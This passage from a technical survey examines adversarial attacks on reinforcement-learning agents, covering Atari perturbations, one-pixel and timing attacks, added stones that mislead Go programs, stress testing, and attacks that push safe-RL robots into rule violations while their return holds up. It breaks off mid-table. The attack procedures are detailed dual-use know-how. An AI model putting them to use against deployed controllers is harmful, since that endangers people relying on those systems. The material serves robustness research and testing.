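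To compare run A with run B, take the gradients from A and compute

Λ = average of (G_B·gᵢ)² / average of (G_A·gᵢ)².

If Λ = 1, B's main direction fits A's gradients as well as A's own does. For example, if run A has gradients (3, 0) and (0, 1), then G_A = (1, 0) and the denominator is 4.5. If G_B = (0.8, 0.6), the numerator is (5.76 + 0.36)/2 = 3.06, so Λ = 3.06/4.5 = 0.68.

Korkmaz compared normal play with a second normal run and with runs under attack:

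| Game | Second normal run | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool | Elastic-net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| BankHeist | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| RoadRunner | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Pong | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

In Freeway, the main sensitive direction was almost the same from one normal run to the next. In Pong it varied much more, even though a single reused direction had an impact of 1.0. A direction can evidently ruin a Pong agent's performance without being the agent's main sensitive direction.

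Λ fell under every attack, which Korkmaz attributes to the perturbations exposing different non-robust features. An agent under attack also reaches different states, which could also change Λ, and the measurement doesn't separate the two effects. The Carlini-Wagner attack used a confidence margin of 10, so its perturbations were not minimal.

For SA-DDQN agents, the main direction was concentrated on fewer pixels than for ordinary agents, and in different places. In RoadRunner and Freeway, the size of the gradient also varied much more from state to state. Because Korkmaz standardised these sizes, they show that the robust agents' sensitivity was more uneven, but they don't show that it was higher on average.

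Korkmaz calls the ordinary and robust agents' directions "disjoint", which is hard to reconcile with the 2022 paper's conclusion that the agents share "the exact same" directions. The transfer results support the weaker claim that an ordinary agent's direction can harm a robust agent without being that agent's main weakness. The evidence for disjoint directions consists of heat maps, with no value of Λ between the two kinds of agent, so the amount of overlap is unknown.

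The concentration on a few pixels also complicates the finding about low frequencies. A change to a single pixel contains every spatial frequency equally, and in the 2024 results the robust agents' main directions were spread more evenly over frequencies. One study analysed a finished perturbation and the other a starting gradient, so both results can be correct. Together they suggest that "low-frequency" is too simple a description of what robust agents are sensitive to.

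### Newer agents

At least one agent newer than Double DQN is much harder to mislead with a fixed perturbation. *CIVA* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attacked DreamerV3, an agent with an internal memory, using a budget of 24/255 per pixel. That is over nine times the 0.01 at which fixed perturbations ruined the DQN agent's play in Pong. A fixed perturbation made with the method of Tekgul and colleagues reduced DreamerV3's Pong score only from 21 to 18. Since a Pong score can fall to −21, this is an impact of 0.07 on Korkmaz's scale.

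Their own attack reuses 32 patterns instead of one. To find them, it computes 600 perturbations that lower the agent's estimate of its future return, then extracts the patterns that best reproduce those perturbations. During play, it adjusts only how much of each pattern to add. The attack reduced the Pong score to 3, an impact of 0.43.

On a simulated walking task, the 32 patterns reduced the return by 26%, while 32 random patterns reduced it by 7%. The sensitive directions still seem to lie in a small part of the input space, even if attacking one of them is no longer enough. The evidence is weak because each result comes from only five episodes. The attack also began only at step 200, after the agent had had time to score.

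Fixed perturbations can also transfer between newer robot policies. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (2025) tested five kinds of policy that learn by imitating demonstrations. One was a diffusion policy, which builds its actions by gradually removing noise. In a task called Square, a perturbation computed on the diffusion policy reduced a simpler policy's success rate to 4%, compared with 64% under random noise. A perturbation computed on the simpler policy had little effect on the diffusion policy, which still succeeded 93% of the time. In an easier task, Lift, the simpler policy also succeeded 93% of the time under the diffusion policy's perturbation.

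### Detecting a perturbation during play

In *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023) look for signs that an attacker has optimised an observation. Suppose the attacker minimises J(s) + (c/2)‖s − s₀‖², where J is low when the agent confidently takes the attacker's chosen action and s₀ is the true observation. At a local minimum, this sum can't curve downwards in any direction. The distance term has curvature c, so the curvature of J must be at least −c. An ordinary observation needn't satisfy this limit, because training adjusts the network's weights and not its input. Strong negative curvature is therefore a sign of an unaltered observation.

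Their detector estimates the curvature with one gradient and two evaluations of the policy:

1. Compute the gradient of J, using the agent's current preferred action as the target.
2. Take a small step in the direction of the gradient's signs.
3. Subtract the change in J that the gradient predicts from the actual change.
4. Raise an alarm if the result is too far from its average in clean games.

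If the gradient predicts a rise of 0.10 and J rises by only 0.04, the result is −0.06. Clean observations usually gave negative values, and perturbed ones gave higher values. With the threshold set so that 1% of clean observations caused an alarm, the detection rates across seven games were:

| Attack | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99% | 100% |
| DeepFool | 86% | 99.6% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 71% | 99% |
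| Elastic-net | 69% | 94% |
| Carlini-Wagner, adapted to evade the detector | 38% | 85% |

An earlier detector, which measures how the network responds to random noise, caught at most 12% of the ordinary Carlini-Wagner perturbations. The adapted attack added the detector's measurement to its objective and ran for up to 30,000 iterations. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen considered only settings that reduced the attack's impact by at most 10%, so an attacker willing to do less damage could probably escape detection more often.

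A false-alarm rate of 1% means about ten false alarms in a clean episode of 1,000 decisions, so a practical system would have to combine evidence from several frames. If detections were independent, ten perturbed frames would cause at least one alarm 99% of the time even at the 38% detection rate, compared with 10% of the time for ten clean frames. Neighbouring frames are similar, so the real advantage would be smaller. An alarm also doesn't identify the action the agent should have taken.

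Tekgul and colleagues built a detector that monitors the agent's actions instead of its observations. It learns how often each action follows another in normal play and raises an alarm when an episode departs too far from that pattern. In Pong, it detected all five of their attacks on all three agents without a false alarm. It was less reliable in Breakout, where an agent under attack often lost before the detector had recorded enough actions. An attacker could also evade it by perturbing fewer frames, though this would make the attack less effective.

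## Few pixels, few frames, few stones: other ways to count a small change

An attack can also be small in the number of pixels it changes, time steps it attacks or, in a board game, pieces it adds. Minimizing these counts requires search methods other than gradient descent, because a count changes only in whole-number steps and so has no useful gradient.

### A smooth stand-in for the ℓ0 count

The ℓ0 norm treats a change of 0.001 to one input the same as a change of 1, and finding its exact minimum is NP-hard. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace the count with a smooth function:

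Σᵢ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001.

An unchanged entry adds 0 and a large change adds almost 1. For δ = (0.3, 0, −0.4), the sum is 1.98, while the true number of changed entries is 2. The slope is about 17 at a change of 0.03 but only 0.03 at a change of 0.4, so gradient descent shrinks small changes and barely affects large ones.

The attack divides this sum by the number of inputs, which keeps it below 1, and adds a loss. The loss is the original class's lead plus 1 until the answer changes, and 0 afterwards. Every successful perturbation therefore scores better than every failed one, and the attack doesn't need the weight c that the Carlini-Wagner attack spends most of its time finding. Each iteration has three steps:

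1. Compute the gradient, rescale it so that its largest entry is 1, take a step and clip the pixels to their valid range.
2. Set every entry of δ smaller than a threshold τ to zero.
3. Raise τ slightly if the answer has changed, and lower it if not.

The threshold τ starts at 0.3, and both the step size and the adjustments to τ shrink during the run. Step 2 is essential because without it, the smooth count led to tiny changes in every input.

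On an ordinary ImageNet classifier, σ-zero changed a median of 5 inputs, compared with 12 for FMN. Each colour channel counts separately, so 5 inputs can be as few as two pixels. Another attack changed a median of 7 but took 232 seconds per image, compared with 1.2 for σ-zero. On the CIFAR-10 classifier that best resisted sparse changes, the medians were 32 for σ-zero and 52 for FMN. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues still built their ℓ0 ensembles around σ-zero. All these tests used image classifiers, but σ-zero needs only scores and gradients, which a deep Q-network also provides.

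### One pixel in an Atari frame

*Minimalistic Attacks* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2019) attacks Atari policies without gradients. The attacker can submit an observation and read the resulting action probabilities, but can't look inside the network. For DQN, a softmax turns the action values into these probabilities.

The search maximises a score. If o is the action the policy chose before the attack, then

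score = (highest probability of any other action) − (probability of o),

with both probabilities taken after the perturbation. Ties aside, the score is positive exactly when the action changes. Earlier attacks maximised the distance between the old and new probabilities, which doesn't guarantee a switch. A shift from (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) to (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) is large, but the first action still wins and the score is −0.20. A shift from (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) to (0.37, 0.38, 0.25) is tiny, but the action changes and the score is 0.01.

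A genetic algorithm searches over the positions and values of n pixels:

1. Create ten random candidates, each a list of n positions and the change to make at each one.
2. Keep the two with the highest scores.
3. Produce eight new candidates by combining parts of existing ones and by adding random noise.
4. Repeat until a score is positive or the search has evaluated 400 candidates.

The user chooses n, the number of pixels to change, beforehand, and Qu and colleagues tried values from 1 to 10. An 84 by 84 frame has 7,056 pixels, each of which can take 255 other values, so there are about 1.8 million ways to change a single pixel. A search that tests 400 of them can easily miss one that works, so the number of pixels it needs is only an upper bound on the minimum.

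The search was much faster when it started from the perturbation that had worked on the previously attacked frame. Sometimes that perturbation worked again without any further search, much as Korkmaz's reused directions did.

To choose which frames to attack, Qu and colleagues used the entropy of the action probabilities,

−Σₐ p(a) log p(a) / log m,

where m is the number of actions. It is 1 when all actions are equally likely and close to 0 when the policy strongly prefers one. With four actions, probabilities of (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) give 0.12. The attack perturbs only frames below a chosen threshold. In Pong these were the frames where the ball was near the paddle.

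They tested agents from four training algorithms (DQN, PPO, A2C and ACKTR) on six games: Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders, Seaquest, Qbert and Beam Rider. On most games, four pixels or fewer were enough to ruin the agents' play almost completely. The clearest results were:

| Game and agent | Pixels changed | Frames attacked | Score before | Score under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, all four algorithms | 1 | Those with below-average entropy | Varies | Down by more than half |
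| Qbert, DQN | 2 | Those with below-average entropy | 10,000 | 0 |
| Qbert, PPO | 4 | Those with entropy below about 0.6 | 14,000 | 2,000 |
| Breakout, DQN | 1 | 6 of about 535 | 224 | 13.7 |

One pixel is about 0.01% of a frame, and six frames are about 1% of an episode. The second figure is small partly because a Breakout player has five lives and loses one by missing the ball, so six attacked frames are roughly one per life. The PPO agent's score also fell sharply after attacks on 27 frames.

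A good score without an attack didn't predict resistance to one. In Space Invaders, the A2C agent started ahead of the DQN agent but lost its score faster as more pixels were attacked. Comparing algorithms at one entropy threshold is less reliable. Multiplying all of a DQN agent's action values by ten leaves its actions unchanged but lowers the entropy, so the same threshold would select more frames to attack. Qu and colleagues suggest that DQN looked more stable in Pong and Seaquest because the threshold selected fewer of its frames.

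The pixel count was small, but each pixel could change as much as the image format allows, from black to white. Such a change has an ℓ∞ size of 1. If it affects one frame of the stack, its ℓ2 size is also 1, more than the 0.66 from moving all 28,224 entries by one grey level. A person could see a change this large, and since the ball in Breakout covers only a few pixels, a single bright pixel may even look like a second ball. In that case, the agent is reacting to something that would matter if it were real. One-pixel attacks therefore show that the policy depends heavily on single inputs, but they don't show that it reacts to invisible changes.

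### Choosing the moment

An attacker who can perturb or skip each step of an L-step episode has 2ᴸ possible schedules. Lin and colleagues avoided searching through these by using a rule. At each step, they subtracted the probability of the agent's least preferred action from that of its most preferred one. They attacked only when the difference exceeded a threshold, and pushed the agent towards its least preferred action.

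On average over five Atari games, attacking 25% of the steps reduced the reward as much as attacking all of them. The agents were trained with A3C or DQN, and the DQN agents were more vulnerable in every game except Pong.

This rule and the entropy rule both measure how strongly the agent prefers an action. Neither looks at what happens after a wrong one. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict the consequences directly. Their "critical point attack" works as follows:

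1. Train a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action.
2. Use it to forecast where the agent will be a few steps from now if nobody interferes.
3. Forecast the same for every short sequence of wrong actions.
4. Attack if one of these sequences leads far enough from the undisturbed forecast, according to a measure of danger chosen for the task.

In the driving simulator TORCS, the measure was the car's distance from the centre of the road. The attack considered 200 steering angles at each step and looked three steps ahead. Changing the steering at a single well-chosen step usually caused a collision or loss of control. The model identified the critical moments with 81.5% accuracy.

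A second method, the "antagonist attack", needs no hand-made danger measure. It trains another agent, rewarded for the victim's losses, to decide when to attack and which action to cause. Sun and colleagues compared the number of attacked steps that each method needed for a similar loss of return:

| Task | Critical point attack | Antagonist attack | Lin and colleagues' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 2 | 3 | 6 |
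| Breakout | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| TORCS | 1 | Not reported | About 80 |

On four simulated robot tasks, the antagonist needed one step for Hopper, two for an inverted pendulum, three for Walker2d and five for HalfCheetah.

The driving results explain the large gap in the last column. Lin and colleagues' rule tended to attack on straights, where the agent strongly preferred one action because driving straight earned more reward. Mistakes there were easy to correct, whereas the critical point attack struck at corners, where the car was already unstable. An agent's confidence is therefore a poor guide to how much harm a wrong action will do.

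Sun and colleagues describe the older rule as needing to attack 25% of the steps, but in their own runs it needed 9% in Pong and 4.5% in Breakout. The 25% was an average over five games for matching an attack on every step, while the lower figures were for matching the damage of the new attacks.

The counts for Pong and Breakout also seem to refer to one missed ball, not a whole game. At two steps per ball, losing 21 points in Pong would take 42 attacked steps. Sun and colleagues don't report how large each perturbation was. They used the Carlini-Wagner method to produce each wrong action the schedule required, but they describe that step only for networks that output action probabilities, and the driving and robot agents output continuous values. The results are good evidence that a few wrong actions can ruin an episode, but weaker evidence that small perturbations can cause those actions.

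### Extra stones on a Go board

Go comes closer than Atari to having a correct action in each position. Two players take turns placing black and white stones to surround territory, and a strong program can estimate each move's chance of winning. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used such estimates to look for perturbations that should not change the best move.

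The targets were KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and CGI, four programs modelled on AlphaZero. Each has a network that outputs a probability for every move and an estimated chance of winning. During play, the program improves on these outputs with a tree search. Each simulation in the search follows one promising line of moves and evaluates the resulting position.

#### Keeping the right move right

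The perturbation adds one stone, or one black and one white stone, to a position from a recorded game. The same player is still to move. An "examiner", KataGo with 800 simulations per position, checks the result:

- The new position must have nearly the same chance of winning as the old one, within 0.1.
- Each added stone must be worth no more than a pass, again within 0.1.
- Each stone must lie in territory that already clearly belongs to one side.

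The examiner could itself misread the new position, so Lan and colleagues also made it evaluate the best move from the original position.

A changed move counts as a blunder only if the program's original move is good in both the original and changed positions, and its new move lowers the chance of winning by at least 50 percentage points in both. If the player to move has a 90% chance of winning, for example, the blunder must reduce it to 40% or less. These conditions make the correct answer nearly the same before and after the change, which no Atari test can guarantee.

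Three amateur players checked 100 examples. They quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them, and agreed about the rest after longer thought. They could recognise every blunder by a network playing without search, but only 70% of the blunders by programs with search, whose mistakes were subtler.

#### Searching backwards through a game

Stones are discrete, so there is no gradient to follow. An average game has about 600,000 possible altered positions, and running 800 simulations on each would take far too long, so Lan and colleagues used two shortcuts.

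The search started at the end of the game and worked backwards. A stone that would gain territory late in the game would usually have gained it earlier too, so once the examiner rejects a stone because it is meaningful, the search can skip it in earlier positions.

They also ran the target program before the examiner. Suppose the aim is a win estimate that is wrong by at least 0.5. The true chance of winning may differ by at most 0.1 between the two positions, so the target's new estimate must differ from the examiner's original one by at least 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. This test eliminated more than 99% of the candidates without a new examiner run. The whole search was usually over 100 times faster than checking everything.

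#### How often the programs blundered

Lan and colleagues first tested the networks without search, on 99 games by AlphaGo programs and top human players. The table gives the share of games in which at least one altered position caused a blunder:

| Program | One added stone | Up to two added stones |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 70% | 92% |
| Leela Zero | 92% | 97% |
| ELF OpenGo | 93% | 97% |
| CGI | 87% | 96% |

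These are rates per game, and a single bad position among thousands is enough for a game to count. They don't mean that two random stones would usually confuse KataGo. But in 48% of games, the search found a blunder that lowered KataGo's chance of winning by at least 0.9.

Search helped, but only after a certain point. On 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself, KataGo's results were:

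| Simulations | Blunder, one stone | Blunder, up to two stones | Win estimate wrong by 0.5, up to two stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (network alone) | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% | 95% |
| 25 | 79% | 100% | 89% |
| 50 | 21% | 68% | 58% |

A small amount of search made one-stone blunders more common. The search uses the network's probabilities to choose which moves to explore, so if the right move starts with a very low probability, a short search may never explore it. The paper's abstract gives 58% as the rate of losing moves at 50 simulations, but its results give 68% for losing moves and 58% for wrong win estimates. With only 19 games, each game accounts for about five percentage points, so only the large differences mean much.

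The table stops at 50 simulations, and the method could not have gone far beyond 800. It counts a move as a blunder only if KataGo's own network evaluates it as one after 800 simulations, in some cases with the original best move as a hint. The test is good at finding mistakes that more search would correct, but it can't find those that the 800-simulation search also makes.

Part of the weakness came from move order. These networks receive recent positions as well as the current one (eight in total for AlphaGo Zero). The added stones appear as the latest moves and push the real ones back, so adding two stones changes far more than two inputs. Lan and colleagues averaged KataGo's output with its output for a reordered history that ended in different moves. Without any search, this reduced one-stone blunders from 84% to 58% of games, and two-stone blunders from 100% to 89%. The remaining failures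 are harder to attribute to move order.

#### Later Go programs

Later studies tested Go programs with hostile opponents instead of added stones. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained to exploit KataGo over whole games. The program gets KataGo to build a ring of stones and then captures the ring. The paper reports that this attack works even when KataGo uses up to ten million simulations per move.

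In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) repeated this kind of test on newer programs. By then KataGo had trained on positions from the ring attack, and the original attacker no longer won. A retrained attacker still beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games at 65,536 simulations. Another beat a program built on a different type of network, a vision transformer, in 78% of games at the same number of simulations. More search therefore doesn't remove every weakness, though it sharply reduced the blunders that Lan and colleagues found.

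Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, tested networks on 24 games from the ring attack. Adding transformer layers, which combine information from across the board, lowered the attack probability from 70% to 24%.

None of these three results gives a minimum distance. An opponent's win from a strange position shows that the program can lose there, but it doesn't provide an almost identical position in which the same program chose the right move. Lan and colleagues' method finds such pairs of positions, but it offers no way to make a real game reach the altered position.

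## From a changed action to an unsafe outcome

A changed action matters for safety only if it leads to an event that a safety rule forbids, such as a collision. Many changed actions cause no such event, as in the earlier example of a policy whose top two actions were almost equally good. An attack can cause a forbidden event without lowering the agent's return, so tests that measure only lost return can miss it.

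### Three distances

Suppose an attacker may shift every observation in an episode by up to ε. For a given policy and starting state, there are three distances to measure:

- the action distance: the smallest ε at which some action changes
- the return distance: the smallest ε at which the attacker can lower the return by a stated amount
- the safety distance: the smallest ε at which the attacker can cause a forbidden event.

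A hypothetical delivery robot earns reward for speed but must stay below 1.5 m/s. A perturbation of 0.01 makes it pass a pillar on the left instead of the right, which has no consequences. At 0.03, the robot underestimates its speed and accelerates to 1.8 m/s, which breaks the speed limit and earns more reward. At 0.08, it stops and loses most of its return. The action distance is 0.01, the safety distance is 0.03 and the return distance is 0.08. If a test measured only lost return, the robot would count as robust up to 0.08.

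If the policy and the environment are both deterministic and the normal episode is safe, the action distance is never larger than the return distance or the safety distance, because the episode stays the same unless an action changes. Either of those two can be the smaller, since a robot that stops in an empty corridor loses return without breaking a rule.

### The most likely route to a failure

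Adaptive stress testing searches a simulation for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, argue that likelihood matters because a tester can nearly always find some failure. For example, no controller could avoid a crash if an oncoming driver swerved into the car's lane at the last moment.

At each step t, the simulation applies a disturbance xₜ, such as a gust of wind, a sensor error or another driver's manoeuvre. A probability model p(xₜ | sₜ) describes how likely each disturbance is in the current state. The search solves

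maximise p(x₀ | s₀) · p(x₁ | s₁) · … · p(x_T₋₁ | s_T₋₁), subject to the final state being a failure.

Lee and colleagues turn this into a reinforcement learning problem. An adversary chooses the disturbances and receives a reward of log p(xₜ | sₜ) at each step. At the end, it receives a bonus if a failure has occurred and otherwise a penalty equal to the miss distance, such as how far apart two aircraft were at their closest. Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among failures, the more likely ones earn a higher total reward. If the difference between bonus and penalty is large enough, the adversary looks for a failure first and then for a more likely one.

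#### Why this is a minimum-perturbation problem

Suppose each disturbance has n entries, all of them independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance σ². The density of one disturbance is

p(xₜ) = (2πσ²)^(−n/2) · exp(−‖xₜ‖₂² / (2σ²)).

The logarithm of the product over T steps is

−(nT/2) log(2πσ²) − (1/(2σ²)) Σₜ ‖xₜ‖₂².

The first term is the same for every sequence of T steps, and 1/(2σ²) is a positive constant, so maximising the likelihood means minimising Σₜ ‖xₜ‖₂², the total squared ℓ2 size of the disturbances. If the disturbances are errors in the observations, adaptive stress testing becomes a minimum-perturbation attack on a whole episode, where the constraint is that the episode ends in failure instead of that the answer changes.

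If the entries have different variances, the search must divide each entry by its standard deviation before squaring it. If errors persist from one step to the next, as they would with a dirty lens, the sum of squares no longer gives the likelihood. Every sequence must also have the same number of steps, because each extra step changes the first term.

Suppose a car leaves its lane if sensor errors push it 1 m sideways within ten steps. One error of 1 m has a squared size of 1, while the squared sizes of ten 0.1 m errors sum to 0.1. With σ = 0.1 m, the ten small errors are e⁴⁵, or about 3 × 10¹⁹, times as likely as the large one. An attack that minimised the number of altered frames would choose the large error. If the car keeps correcting its position, the effects of early errors fade, so the most likely sequence has its largest errors just before the failure.

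#### Aircraft and a pedestrian crossing

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They searched for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The search found these collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. Random simulation found none in the two-aircraft encounters when given the same computing time.

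In one failure, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds between an instruction to climb and the pilot's response. By the time the pilot climbed, the other aircraft was above. The disturbances in these tests were the pilots' commands, and the simulated sensors had no noise, so the failures come from unusual flying and not from false observations. Lee and colleagues chose starting positions likely to lead to a near collision, so the 18% is not an accident rate.

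The method can also compare two systems. Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 starting positions for near collisions that happened with ACAS X but not with TCAS, the older system, and found them for 10 positions. They also ran the reverse search and found near collisions that happened with TCAS but not with ACAS X for 22 positions.

In *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) applied the method to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. They replaced the log likelihood with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a disturbance is from its average after allowing for different variances. They summed the distances without squaring them, so the total does not exactly match the Gaussian likelihood. Under a Gaussian, nine disturbances of size 1 are as likely as one of size 3, because the squares add up to 9 in both cases. The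 unsquared totals are 9 and 3, so their search favours a few large disturbances over many small ones.

They compared several search algorithms from 32 starting situations. Tree search, the kind of algorithm Lee and colleagues used, found collisions in 21 of them, and its smallest total distance was 145.8. A recurrent network trained on the whole range of starting situations found collisions in 25, with a smallest total of 98.9, so tree search had overestimated the smallest total by at least 47%. Like the attacks on single decisions, stress testing gives only an upper bound on the distance to failure.

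### A lower bound on the safety distance

A certificate for a single action treats every change of action as a failure. Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik (2022), in *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, instead compute a lower bound on the safety distance, which allows harmless changes. Their algorithm works through a list of increasing values of ε:

1. Simulate the episode without an attack and check that it stays safe.
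2. For the next ε on the list, find a set of actions at each step that is certain to include every action the attacker could cause.
3. Simulate what follows each newly possible action, including any further attacks.
4. If a branch reaches an unsafe state, stop and return the previous ε. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

Suppose an attacker with ε = 1/255 cannot stop a car from keeping its lane. At 2/255, the attacker can make the car slow down, which is safe on every branch. At 3/255, the attacker may be able to make it change lanes into another car. The algorithm certifies 2/255, whereas a certificate that the action stays the same would only reach 1/255. The true safety distance may be larger than 2/255, because the set of possible actions in step 2 can include actions that no perturbation would cause.

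Wu and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator with three scenarios: a one-way highway, a two-way road and a highway exit. A state was unsafe if the car collided or came within one distance unit of another vehicle. One network estimated the positions of other vehicles from an image, and a second chose the action from those estimates. This split lets the safety rule refer to real positions, and the same rule would be very hard to define in terms of pixels.

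The search stayed manageable, with the algorithm exploring less than 0.01% of the full tree of possible episodes for a horizon of 10 steps and less than 0.001% for 15 steps. Policies with ordinary training or simple adversarial training had no meaningful certified distance, so the certificate is useful only for policies trained for it. Training the whole policy to resist perturbations and the vehicle-position network to stay accurate under them gave the best balance of certified safety and normal reward.

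The guarantee covers at most 15 decisions from a known starting state in a deterministic simulator. If other drivers could react in several ways, the algorithm would have to check every reaction as well, and the tree would grow much faster.

### Attacks that break safety rules without lowering the return

Some training methods track safety separately from reward. Each step that breaks a rule adds to a violation total, and training maximizes reward while keeping the expected total below a limit. Liu, Guo and colleagues studied how such policies behave under attack in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022).

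A policy is called "tempting" if it earns more reward than the best policy that respects the safety limit. Every tempting policy must exceed the limit, because no policy within the limit can earn more than the best one. So if an attack makes the best safe policy earn more than it would without the attack, it also makes that policy unsafe.

The best safe policy uses its whole cost allowance, so any attack that raises its cost at all breaks the limit. Suppose the limit on average cost is 5, and one policy earns 100 at a cost of 3 while a tempting but unsafe one earns 150 at a cost of 25. An agent that followed the unsafe policy in one episode out of eleven would have an average cost of exactly 5 and earn about 104.5, so the policy with a cost of 3 is not the best safe policy.

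Liu and colleagues tested a simulated car, a drone and a four-legged "ant". In the Run task, the robot earned reward for speed but had to stay between two boundaries and below a speed limit. In the Circle task, it earned reward for running in a circle that extended beyond the safe area. They fixed the ℓ∞ budget in advance and did not search for the smallest harmful perturbation. Each cell gives the average return followed by the average safety cost:

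| Task and ε | No attack | Largest action change, in risky states only | Attack that maximises cost | Attack that maximises reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run, 0.05 | 561 / 0.2 | 559 / 3.7 | 625 / 184 | 625 / 184 |
| Drone-Run, 0.025 | 346 / 0 | 345 / 1.8 | 340 / 79 | 359 / 79 |
| Ant-Run, 0.025 | 703 / 1.3 | 702 / 2.5 | 693 / 66 | 714 / 121 |
| Car-Circle, 0.05 | 447 / 1.3 | 407 / 22 | 248 / 39 | 296 / 89 |
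| Drone-Circle, 0.025 | 707 / 4.6 | 635 / 29 | 153 / 24 | 122 / 20 |
| Ant-Circle, 0.025 | 187 / 4.5 | 185 / 5.3 | 186 / 67 | 232 / 81 |

The reward-maximising attack raised the return in four of the six tasks while multiplying the safety cost. An operator who monitored only the car's return in the Run task would have seen an 11% improvement.

Attacks that aim to lower reward are often less dangerous. A robot that slows down or wanders off loses return, but it may also stay away from hazards, and the drop in return signals a problem. Liu and colleagues found that changing the action as much as possible at every step lowered the return effectively but mostly failed to raise the safety cost. In Car-Circle, it raised the cost less than random noise did. The version in the table did somewhat better because it attacked only when the robot was already at risk.

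The Circle results for the car and the drone fit the theory less well, because the "maximum reward" attack lowered the car's return by 34% and the drone's by 83%. A likely reason is that the attack relies on action values, which stop being accurate while the attack continues. The theory also describes an optimal policy, and these policies were only well trained.

Liu and colleagues also prove a bound on how much a single perturbed observation can raise the expected cost:

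2Lε × (p + γ/(1 − γ)) × (largest cost per step).

Here L is the rate at which the action probabilities can change with the observation, and p is the highest probability that any single action leads directly to an unsafe state. With γ = 0.99, Lε = 0.01 and a largest cost of 1, the bound is 1.98 when p = 0 and 2.00 when p = 1. The bound is therefore almost the same for a car on an empty road as for one at the edge of a cliff. It is a reason to train smooth policies, but it is of little use for identifying dangerous states.

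#### Attacks without access to the controller

The attacks in the table used the policy's network and its estimates of reward and cost. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that an attacker could cause violations without access to the network or the estimates. Its attacks also used fixed ℓ∞ budgets, three for each of five simulated tasks.

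Without an attack, a drone in the Run task had no violations and a return of 1,137. At the smallest attack budget, it averaged 9 violations in an episode of at most 300 steps, and its return fell to 829. At the largest budget, it averaged 256 violations, but its return was 964, which is closer to normal than at the smallest budget.

In MetaDrive, a road-driving simulator, the largest budget raised the average cost from 0.01 to 11.9, while the return fell only from 256.5 to 246.7. Only driving faster than 10 km/h counted as a violation, and an episode could last 1,001 steps, so this is evidence of occasional speeding, not crashes.

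Total cost can also be misleading when episodes end early, because violations have less time to accumulate. As ε rose from 0.01 to 0.20 for the drone in the Circle task, the cost per step rose from 0.092 to 0.264, and the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4% to 94%. Fan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting early endings alongside cost and return. Early endings may also help explain the low returns and moderate costs that Liu and colleagues found for this task.

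Fan and colleagues repeated the attack on a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs under attack, none of 20 runs without an attack, and none of 5 runs with random noise of the same ℓ∞ size. The perturbation changed a compressed code of the camera image, along with the robot's measured speed and turn rate, so the budget of 0.1 can't be converted directly into a change in the scene or in the camera's pixels.

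#### Robust training and safety margins

Training can reduce these violations, but the two studies differ on which method works. Liu and colleagues trained policies against their own attacks. For the ant in the Run task, this cut the cost under the maximum-reward attack from 121 to 1.6, but also lowered the return without an attack from 703 to 596. Training with a penalty on changes of action, like the one in SA-DQN, left the cost at 123.

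Fan and colleagues attacked policies that Liu's group had released and found almost the opposite. In the car's Circle task, adversarial training against the cost attack only reduced violations from 97 to 65, while one version of the penalty reduced them to 0.8. In the drone's Run task, the adversarially trained policies broke the rules more often than the undefended one. The different budgets probably explain part of the disagreement. Fan and colleagues used ε = 0.10 for this comparison, while Liu and colleagues trained and tested at 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the drone. Fan and colleagues also tested only one trained policy for each task and defence, so chance differences between training runs may matter.

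Driving more cautiously also helped. Some cars in the Run task had learned to drive more slowly, with returns of 721 to 794 instead of 853. They had no violations at ε = 0.10 and 29 to 68 at ε = 0.20, where the faster car had 257. For these attacks, the slower cars' safety distance was between 0.10 and 0.20, while the faster car already broke the rules more often than normal at 0.05. A car driving well below the speed limit can make a larger error before exceeding it, so a policy can gain safety distance even if its network is no less sensitive.

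### Robots that follow written instructions

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs a robot's movements. In *RedVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how ordinary corruptions of the image or instruction affect such a model in simulated household tasks. They used fixed types of corruption and did not optimise them to cause harm or search for the smallest harmful size. The results in scenes without an added hazard were:

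| Change to the input | Task success | Unsafe behaviour |
|---|---|---|
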